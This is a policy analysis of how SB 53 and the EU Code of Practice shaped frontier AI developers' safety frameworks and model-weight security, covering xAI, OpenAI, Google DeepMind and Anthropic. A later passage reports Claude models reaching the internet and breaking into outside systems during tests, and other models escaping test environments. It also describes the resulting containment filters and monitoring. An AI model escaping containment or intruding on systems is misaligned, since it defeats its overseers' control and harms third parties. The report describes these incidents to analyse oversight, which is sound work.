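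Google has kept everything in one document. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of the research centre GovAI welcomed this and found that the clearer account of risk management helps readers see how Google meets some of its regulatory duties. The reviewer praised SL2+ but called the new governance section thin because it does not explain who can block a release.

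### OpenAI wrote a second framework for regulators

OpenAI, by contrast, kept its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and added a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. According to the passages that METR reproduced, the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required "appropriate security controls" during development for any model that crossed its "High" capability threshold. OpenAI (2026) said it added the new framework to explain how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, including SB 53 and the Code. The older framework still governs practices that go beyond the law.

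OpenAI's new document is both the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and the public summary of the fuller framework that the Code requires. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, the period SB 53 sets.

In the security chapter, OpenAI groups its controls under the subjects of the Code's Appendices 4.2 to 4.5, in the same order: protection of unreleased weights, hardening of interface access, insider threats and security assurance. Under these headings it lists encryption in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person, limits on the rate of access, staff screening, and sandboxes that restrict what a running model can send out.

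OpenAI's list of controls omits much of the Code's detail. It does not mention confidential computing, a register of every copy of the weights or a minimum strength of encryption. The Code calls for a check on access rights at least every six months, while OpenAI promises "regular review". OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, so it may have these controls anyway, but the omissions limit what the public or California's Attorney General can hold it to.

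The largest gap is that OpenAI describes its defences against insiders but names no outside attacker and no RAND level. It writes that its controls meet "the goals described above", but those goals are general, such as keeping critical assets confidential and available. OpenAI has presumably given the AI Office the Security Goal that the Code requires, but it may leave the goal out of the public summary. A reader in California therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI aims to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

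OpenAI is the most specific of the three about outside testing. It reports external assessments, certification under the security standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2 Type II audits. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent auditor checks whether a company operates the controls it has described over a period of months, but does not estimate whether a particular attacker could steal the weights.

At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no published insider-threat programme for OpenAI's weights. The document now says that the company screens and trains staff and monitors them for unusual activity. OpenAI may have done this for years, but it wrote the document for the two laws, so the laws are the obvious reason for the disclosure.

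### xAI named more attackers and dropped a claim

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) appeared in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit's deadline. xAI never implemented that draft, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the blog of AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies. xAI (2025) replaced it on 20 August, less than three weeks after the EU duty began. The new version contained an unusually strong claim: that xAI's security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

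AI Lab Watch disputed the claim and argued that xAI should at least have outlined its reasons for believing it. It noted that a motivated outsider can recruit an insider, and that a week after the claim, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, accused an engineer of taking the company's entire code repository. Musk's statement was only an accusation, and it concerned code rather than weights. If it was accurate, though, it is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim to have secured critical information against capable thieves.

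In December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI repeated the claim. In support, it listed encryption of weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer. It also stated that the framework complied with SB 53 and copied the statute's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. SB 53 clearly shaped this version, but the security claim was older than the law.

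Six months later, xAI had replaced the claim with a promise to maintain a "Security Goal", the Code's term, and to review it every year. The goal is meant to cover sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable attackers. This goes beyond the Code's minimum list, which leaves out state-sponsored actors. xAI also stopped mentioning SB 53 and cited the Code as the source of its terminology and list of risks.

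xAI now intends to guard against stronger attackers than before, but it no longer tells the public that its defences would stop any of them. Legal caution could explain why it deleted that claim. It is much easier to keep a promise to document a goal than to defend a claim that security is sufficient, and under SB 53 a materially false statement about compliance can lead to a penalty. xAI could also have concluded that the claim was wrong, or that it no longer fitted a framework built on the Code.

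The practices behind xAI's goal changed less than the goal itself. The framework lists the same three controls in almost the same words. xAI added that its standards are based on NIST 800-171, a set of US government requirements for contractors that handle sensitive information, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Another new paragraph on security covers personal data and user content but doesn't mention weights.

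xAI gives no reason for the revision in the document, but its description of the risks suggests one besides the law. In December it reported that its models were still below a human professional at offensive hacking. In June it wrote that frontier models in general could already give attackers meaningful help, including well-resourced groups. More dangerous models are more attractive to states, so xAI had grounds to add state-sponsored attackers whether or not it had signed the Code. The two explanations are also connected, because the Code ties the attackers a company must expect to what its models can do.

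Some of the new text may have come from a competitor. Several sentences on how xAI weighs the risk that remains after safeguards are identical to sentences OpenAI had published a month earlier. One of them refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which OpenAI sets out in tables but xAI's framework does not define. The Code can explain the shared topics but not the identical sentences, so either xAI drew on OpenAI's document or both companies drew on a common source. In either case, the wording reveals little about xAI's own practice.

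The June revision also removed two numerical limits from parts of the framework that do not concern weights. Under the December version, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. The new version is longer and contains more procedure, but it may be harder to check without those limits.

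Now that xAI's claim is gone, none of the three companies states in these documents that its weights are safe from a named class of outside attacker. Google comes closest, saying that its overall security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends. It does not claim to have reached SL2, SL3 or any other level, and it names no outside body that has checked its security. Anthropic uses its own security levels, which the next section covers.

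### What outside graders found

Two organisations have graded the frameworks, and both found them weak. SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, it recorded supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

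Security falls under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21 per cent. This category also includes safeguards against misuse, so the score does not measure weight security alone. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in the category would have scored 54 per cent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* therefore shows that most companies could have promised far more by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry. The low absolute scores are less informative than this gap, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.

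SaferAI also assessed only what companies had written, and its researchers acknowledge that the documents may not reflect practice. Its scores depend on whether a commitment is present, not on its quality. The researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification, and that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left most important decisions open. Such phrases matter more now that SB 53 makes frameworks enforceable, though SaferAI considers it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

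The second, more recent set of grades is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, four of which concern frameworks. Staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded each company in each area. The experts chose their own weightings, and the institute averaged their grades.

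For frameworks, the institute gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. These grades reflect more than the text of a framework, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one. The institute explained that their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which had a framework, received a grade only one step higher.

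The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the US and EU approached. This is the most direct statement by an outside reviewer that the timing of the laws and the frameworks coincided, but the institute did not test other explanations in its index. It also said the frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

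It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Consistent with this, Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that it might put deployment or development on hold if its safeguards were not sufficient, but version 3.1 has no equivalent sentence. So the same companies wrote more about their procedures while promising less about when they would stop, and a count of topics or pages would show only the increase in writing about procedures.

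Neither set of grades can show whether the frameworks improved because of the laws. SaferAI published its scores before any of the 2026 versions in the table existed, and its percentages cannot be converted into the index's letter grades, even though both use the same four headings. In the index, overall grades fell for four of the eight companies that also appeared in the Winter 2025 edition, and only Meta's rose. But the new edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so overall grades are not comparable between the editions. The four framework indicators stayed the same, but evidence collection closed less than a week after OpenAI published its new document and almost four weeks before xAI published its own.

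### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

There is less evidence on the other large developers, and not enough to score them on the five tests. METR's March and December 2025 comparisons list frameworks with the same titles for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, although the text could have changed. In the passages METR quoted in December, the companies tied their safeguards to loosely defined thresholds. Microsoft rated dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and argued that these qualitative categories were more flexible while the science is young. Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed a critical threshold.

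Meta has since published a fuller framework. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with adding detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, but did not list weight security among the improvements it highlighted. It also asked Meta to add measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. Meta refused to sign the Code, so the Code's commitments cannot have required the new text, but SB 53 applies to any developer of Meta's size that trains a large enough model. The institute's index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

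Mistral had published no framework when the index stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, and the institute urged it to publish one. The company had promised one at Seoul and then signed the Code, which does not always require publication. If Mistral provides a model that falls under the safety chapter, it may have written its first framework because of the law and shown it only to the regulator. Public documents would not show that effect of the law.

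## Why does Anthropic keep separate legal and voluntary documents?

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic says the policy concerns the most extreme risks and can go further than the law. Critics say this arrangement means no regulator can enforce the company's strongest promises. OpenAI also wrote a second framework, five months later, but the law's effect is easier to trace at Anthropic because its policy has a longer history and more detail on weight security.

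### The ASL-3 Security Standard

The Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog. Early versions paired dangerous capabilities with sets of required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The numbering is Anthropic's own, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

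Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the ASL-3 Security Standard from version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May 2025. The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

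The standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these groups much more dangerous. The standard is therefore close to RAND's SL3 for outside attackers.

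The standard is weaker on insiders because Anthropic changed it in version 2.2 to exclude insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", whom a footnote defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers an employee who would first have to break into those systems, but not an engineer who already works on them. This is a large exclusion, since the people with access are the best placed to steal the weights. It may also weaken the protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

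Anthropic made this change less than three months before the EU duty began. The draft Code then in circulation called for SL3, so the revision moved away from the coming law. The motive was more likely practical, since Anthropic was about to apply the standard to a real model for the first time.

### The controls Anthropic reported

That model was Claude Opus 4, released the same month. Anthropic had not determined that it needed ASL-3 protection, but could not rule this out and activated the standard as a precaution. It reported more than 100 new security controls and described four in some detail:

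- Limits on outgoing data slow the flow of information from the systems that hold the weights, so that a theft would take longer and be easier to notice.
- Two-party control requires an employee who needs the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
- Software allowlisting lets company devices run only approved programs.
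- Stricter code review applies to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure.

Anthropic called its data limits "preliminary" and said it still needed to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. Paid testers also carried out mock attacks. The report is good evidence of what the company was building, but less so of how hard the weights were to steal.

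The May 2025 report is also useful evidence about timing. In it, Anthropic described its own limits on the rate of output two months before the Commission published the final Code, which calls for such limits in Appendix 4.3. Anthropic had written about two-party control as early as July 2023. The report also links Anthropic's access tools to model weights, which would probably have earned the point that Wang and colleagues withheld. Neither law required Anthropic to disclose anything at the time.

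### A separate document for the law

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as the example. It also said developers would have to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". To comply with the law, it published a document separate from that policy three months later.

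Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. Anthropic said it would use the Frontier Compliance Framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". It said it would continue to use the Responsible Scaling Policy to describe what it considers best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

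The framework borrows from both laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the March 2026 version, the framework uses the Code's term "systemic risk" and defines it with SB 53's figures for deaths and damage. It sets two tiers of capability for each of the four risks the Code names: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and sabotage or loss of control. Anthropic did not list manipulation when it announced the framework in December, so it may have added that risk later with the Code in mind.

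The voluntary policy covers a narrower set of more extreme dangers than the legal document. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on its central concerns and would cover other legal requirements in separate documents. This reason is plausible, because a model that helped criminals cause $1 billion in damage would matter under SB 53 but might fall well below the policy's definition.

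The difference in scope does not explain why Anthropic covers weight security in two separate documents. The same copy of the weights could enable either kind of harm, and the same controls would protect it. Anthropic could have put the ASL-3 Security Standard into the compliance framework word for word.

Anthropic says the compliance framework covers how it protects model weights, as SB 53 requires. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework's mitigations lists threat intelligence, bug bounties, monitoring after release and automated detection, which mainly address misuse of a released model. For protections against theft, the institute draws on the voluntary policy. This suggests that the voluntary policy contains the more specific promises on weights, but does not prove it, because the institute was grading all kinds of safeguards.

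The compliance framework also applies mainly to models Anthropic has released to outside users, though it may cover some internal uses. The voluntary policy's risk reports cover internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. This difference could matter for theft because a company's most valuable weights may belong to an unreleased model.

### Version 3.0 drops the promise of stronger security

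Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 protection remains a commitment, but security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", meant to withstand leading state-sponsored groups, is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund noted that the older policy had called this level of security the ASL-4 standard and presented it as something Anthropic would do itself.

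| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Lists groups in and out of scope for ASL-3 | Commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections; industry recommendations extend to top-tier states |
| Controls | Strong perimeters, secure software and hardware, monitoring, dedicated security staff | Measures at least as robust as ASL-3, though the specifics may change |
| Outside checks | Plans for audits of the security programme's design and implementation | Yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |
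| Trigger for stronger security | Higher capability thresholds, with a required standard for each | Higher thresholds lead to research and monitoring by Anthropic; SL4 is a recommendation |

A later version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, limits the yearly review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every required report without testing whether anyone could steal the weights, so the review does not replace a security audit.

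Anthropic commits to some new security work at the threshold for automated AI research. It will fund ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical development activity, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It recommends that the industry protect even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, a threat its own ASL-3 standard excludes.

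Anthropic justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused to build stronger defences while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund traced this escape clause to a footnote. They found that Anthropic had at first reserved it for an "extreme emergency" and broadened it in the second version.

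Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They stressed that Anthropic had weakened only its future security commitments and had kept the protections already in place. They also welcomed the addition of a public roadmap of safety goals and risk reports every three to six months. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to retain a promise it would not keep. But Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

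Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, even when the policy didn't require a pause. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has the same main parts as version 3.0. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses weight security among the measures that prevent a misaligned model from causing harm inside the company. The report also lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

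### Did the law set a floor or thin out the promises?

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, criticizes Anthropic's use of two documents. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a "dual-track system" with a detailed voluntary policy that nobody can enforce and a vague one that is legally binding. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

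SB 53 gives developers an incentive to keep specific commitments out of the framework it requires, since each one is another commitment they could violate. A developer that also has a voluntary document can move a risky promise there instead of deleting it or accepting that the state can enforce it.

Part of Gallagher's criticism goes too far. The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy, because version 3.0 of the policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and removed its references to cyber operations. The framework also starts from a much lower level of harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, its tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats include required mitigations, which seems to contradict the claim that it attaches none. The institute's summary does not show how specific those mitigations are, so they could still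 be vague.

Anthropic offers a more favourable account. When it announced the compliance framework, it said SB 53 ensured that developers could not "quietly" abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it withdrew the commitment to stronger future security from its voluntary policy, publishing a new version and an explanation. SB 53 was not the reason for this openness, because the voluntary policy was not Anthropic's legal framework.

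Even if Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed it to drop SL4, as long as it published and justified the change. Keeping the documents separate benefited Anthropic more between revisions. If it had failed to maintain its ASL-3 controls in the summer of 2026, California could have brought a case for breaking the compliance framework only if that framework contained a matching promise.

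SB 53 therefore sets a minimum standard that each developer can lower. That standard was never likely to require much of Anthropic, because a law modelled on what careful companies already do will change those companies least. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

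The EU Code may have raised Anthropic's minimum standard for protecting against insider threats. As a signatory, Anthropic must define a Security Goal that covers these threats, and the Code has no exemption like the one Anthropic wrote for staff with access to the weights. Its commitment to the AI Office on insiders should therefore be stronger than the one it made to the public in May 2025. The Security Goal is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic strengthened its controls or only described the same ones differently.

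The order of events also suggests that the law did not cause the weaker voluntary promises. Anthropic narrowed its promise on insiders before either duty applied. It withdrew the SL4 commitment from a document that SB 53 did not bind, and gave competition as the reason. Gallagher reports another motive from Karnofsky that did not depend on the law: the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger costly safeguards.

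Keeping separate documents may have preserved some promises. xAI kept a single framework and deleted its claim to be secure against non-state thieves, while Anthropic kept its ASL-3 commitment in a document the state cannot enforce directly. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast suggests that companies could make fewer voluntary promises if they had to include them all in the legal framework.

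In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to maintain security programmes and submit to independent evaluation, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. This is also hard to reconcile with a simple wish to avoid legal duties. But a general rule would bind its competitors too, which fits its argument about collective action, and supporting a bill is much less of a burden than accepting a duty alone.

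A company can weaken a written promise without weakening its practice. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 1 December that Anthropic was delaying a model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. The delay had nothing to do with weight theft, but the company had by then dropped its commitment to pause.

The law most likely led Anthropic to create the compliance framework and encouraged it to leave its more detailed promises out of that document. There is little evidence that the law caused Anthropic to weaken those promises.

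### The dispute over cloud providers

In late 2025, a critic outside Anthropic argued that the company was probably violating its ASL-3 Security Standard, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from their own data centres, so they control machines that hold copies of the weights. Defending a computer against someone who has physical control of it is extremely hard. The critic reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could get physical access to a machine and extract the weights while it ran the model.

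The critic thought such a theft unlikely and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. But the critic argued that Anthropic had made a promise it could not keep, and that this would make the whole policy less credible.

Anthropic's staff disagreed. A senior security official replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but would not discuss particular partnerships. Another employee first said the scenario was out of scope because the May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders, but later explained that this term was meant for people with authorised access to the weights. The employee said that cloud provider staff with only physical access to the machines were in scope, and the employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. Others in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designs its cloud hardware so that even its most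 senior operators cannot read a customer's data.

Much of the disagreement comes from the footnote, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights" rather than to the weights themselves. Read literally, it could exclude many data-centre workers from the standard. But in its own report, Anthropic treats attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain threat and requires partners to have their own protections against insiders, which suggests otherwise. The critic's reading of the scope therefore seems better, and it matches the employee's later explanation. Whether the weights were actually vulnerable is a separate question that depends on hardware and contracts Anthropic has not made public.

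During the exchange, the Anthropic employee also concluded that the policy had probably been too detailed. Version 3.0, released a few months later, promised in general terms to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3. Public criticism, like legal liability, can therefore make promises vaguer, because outsiders can check precise statements.

If the same dispute arose today, SB 53 would cover only part of it. California's Attorney General could bring a case if Anthropic's compliance framework promised protection against staff at cloud providers and Anthropic had failed to provide it. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy alone would not be enough, because Anthropic has designated the compliance framework, not the policy, as its legal framework.

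SB 53 would apply more easily to a false statement, because it bans false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, not only about its compliance with its framework. If Anthropic knowingly made a false claim that it met ASL-3, it might violate the statute even though the standard is voluntary. But the statute's good-faith exemption would probably cover an honest disagreement about what "insider" means.

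The state might also struggle to learn the facts. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The people who know most about a cloud provider's data centres may not work for Anthropic.

The Code is better suited to this dispute. The Security Goal covers both outsiders and insiders, so Anthropic would gain little by moving cloud staff from one category to the other. The AI Office could ask how the company protects weights on a partner's machines, and request the evidence, without first deciding what Anthropic meant by a footnote in a voluntary policy.

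## Did hiring and security practice change?

Anthropic changed how it guards its model weights in 2026, citing its more capable models and its growing use of AI agents. It moved staff onto security work in April and reduced the number of accounts with access to the systems that hold the weights. Other developers have published less about their practices, and no public dataset appears to track security hiring at any of them. In October 2026 a startup said it had broken into Anthropic's business systems, and federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device. Neither company reported any loss of weights.

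### Anthropic's security push

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

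Fewer people and automated programs at Anthropic now have standing access to the systems that contain model weights or customer data. The company's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure and now monitors its machines more closely for unexpected behaviour.

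Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights, so cutting that access reduces the number of people who fall under this exclusion. But the standard also excludes anyone who can request temporary access, and Anthropic did not say how many accounts it removed or how many remain. The block on outgoing traffic goes further than the limits of May 2025, which only slowed the flow of data. But the block is a default that can have exceptions, and in 2025 Anthropic named exceptions to its controls as a problem it still needed to fix.

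Anthropic said its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It considered Mythos, a model it announced on 7 April, capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its methods for controlling access, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. It did not mention SB 53 or the Code.

The timing supports this explanation. The effort began within days of the Mythos announcement, but three months after SB 53 took effect and eight months after the EU duty began. SB 53 is an unlikely cause, since Anthropic could satisfy the law's clause on weights by describing the security it already had. The Code is more plausible. Appendix 4.3 calls for tight control over access to weights, and a company preparing for the start of the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August would have wanted the work done by early summer. Anthropic may have had several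 reasons and published only some of them. Still, the Code alone would hardly explain why the company paused most new features in April, when it had known the enforcement date for well over a year.

Anthropic said its temporary transfer of 150 engineers was mostly over by the time of its August announcement, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as part of that announcement. A reader could conclude that Anthropic moved the engineers a few weeks after the Commission gained its powers, which would make the move look much more like a response to the law.

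The measures that Anthropic did take in August were meant to contain its models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed that Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moving its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It also built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape. These controls therefore protect weights mainly against a model that tries to copy itself out.

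That month, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to a commentary on its risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

OpenAI also announced security plans after several of its models escaped a test environment. ITPro reported that OpenAI had published an independent review of the incident by METR, while Anthropic was still planning one. A review like this can test a company's explanation of an incident, but it does not measure how well the company protects its weights.

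### Why job counts would mislead

Counting the security jobs that each developer advertises would not make up for the lack of systematic hiring data, because an advertisement shows only that a company wanted to hire someone. Companies repost old vacancies, fill some jobs without advertising them, and use "security" for work on fraud, buildings and customer accounts as well as weights. Anthropic's April effort would barely have appeared in such a count, because the engineers already worked there.

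A job description that mentioned SB 53 or the Code would be better evidence of the law's influence, but the new employee might write compliance reports and not work on the systems that hold the weights. The appointment of a new security chief is also hard to interpret, since that person is usually responsible for the whole company's security.

Growth makes raw counts harder still to read. The figures below are invented and describe no real company.

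| Invented company | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Security staff | 40 | 75 |
| Security staff as a share of all employees | 4% | 3% |
| Staff who protect weights | 10 | 12 |

The company's security team grew by almost 90 per cent in the year after the EU duty began, but its share of all staff fell because the rest of the company grew faster. The company would have needed 100 security staff to keep the same share. Only two of the 35 security staff it added protect weights.

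The law may have had an effect even though the share fell. If the company would have employed only 60 security staff without the law, the law added 15. The share could also fall harmlessly, because a company that doubles its sales force does not need twice as many people to guard the same weights. To estimate the law's effect, a researcher would need dated counts of the people who protect weights and a basis for estimating how many the company would have employed without the law.

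### Spending, certificates and outside tests

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code, and the company warned in the prospectus that a misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. These could weaken the software that guards the weights. The Associated Press reported in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) that Anthropic also told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

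These warnings are weak evidence of whether SB 53 or the Code had any influence. Securities law requires a company to disclose material risks to investors and gives it a reason to list even remote ones. A warning about weak security also isn't evidence that the company spent more on security.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, but neither figure separates out the cost of security. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company with that much cash. The EU maximum is more serious. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and if revenue continued at that pace for a full year, a fine of 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. If fear of a fine led Anthropic to spend more on security, it was probably fear of the EU fine.

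The security audits and certificates that OpenAI and xAI cite in their 2026 frameworks mostly concern general company security, and they may be older than the frameworks. Business customers often ask suppliers for such audits and certificates, so a company has a commercial reason to get them whatever the law requires.

Anthropic has run several bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers to get past the filters that stop people from misusing its models. That bounty ended in May 2025, before the Code was final, and a similar one for Claude Opus 4 replaced it. Neither tested whether an outsider could steal weights.

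A more general bounty covers the security of Anthropic's systems and user data. By May 2026, Anthropic had closed its separate channel for reporting vulnerabilities and was directing researchers to this bounty. The change fits the law, because the Code's Appendix 4.5 calls for bug bounties. However, Anthropic did not cite the Code, and said the programme helps it improve security as its products reach more people. Researchers could find a weakness that would help an attacker reach the weights, but most of their reports probably concern public websites and applications.

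Anthropic's February 2026 risk report treats its bug bounty and its weight security as separate measures. Counting bounties would therefore be a poor way to measure effort to protect weights.

| Sign | Weights or general security? | When it began | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data limits and two-person approval | Weights | Before both duties; reported May 2025 | Precautionary ASL-3 protection for Claude Opus 4 |
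| Anthropic's bounty on misuse filters | Neither | Before both duties; ended May 2025 | Testing safeguards before release |
| Anthropic's general bug bounty | General | Unclear; running by mid-2026 | Products reaching more people |
| Anthropic's security push | Both | April 2026, after both duties | More capable models, more agents, new infrastructure |
| Anthropic's changes to model testing | Mainly containment of models | August 2026, after both duties | Break-ins by its own models |
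| OpenAI's security certificates | General | Unclear; cited May 2026 | Listed in a framework written for both laws |

Only two of these signs clearly concern weights. One predates both duties, and Anthropic explained the other without mentioning a law. The table also focuses heavily on Anthropic, which publishes more about its security than most competitors, so it cannot show that Anthropic did more than they did.

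Public pledges add little evidence that practice changed. In its August statement, Anthropic neither promised to reach a RAND security level nor named a class of attacker that its defences would stop. Google's framework has the clearest references to RAND levels, but they are recommendations.

Outside assessors could check some of this, but their access is limited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When developers share private information, they usually do so under contracts that are not public, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

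Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which rank how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception at the highest. The researchers placed the best current practice at the first level and considered the top two not yet feasible. A company can therefore hire outside testers, as Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have, while the public still has to rely mostly on what the company says.

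### The intrusion at Anthropic

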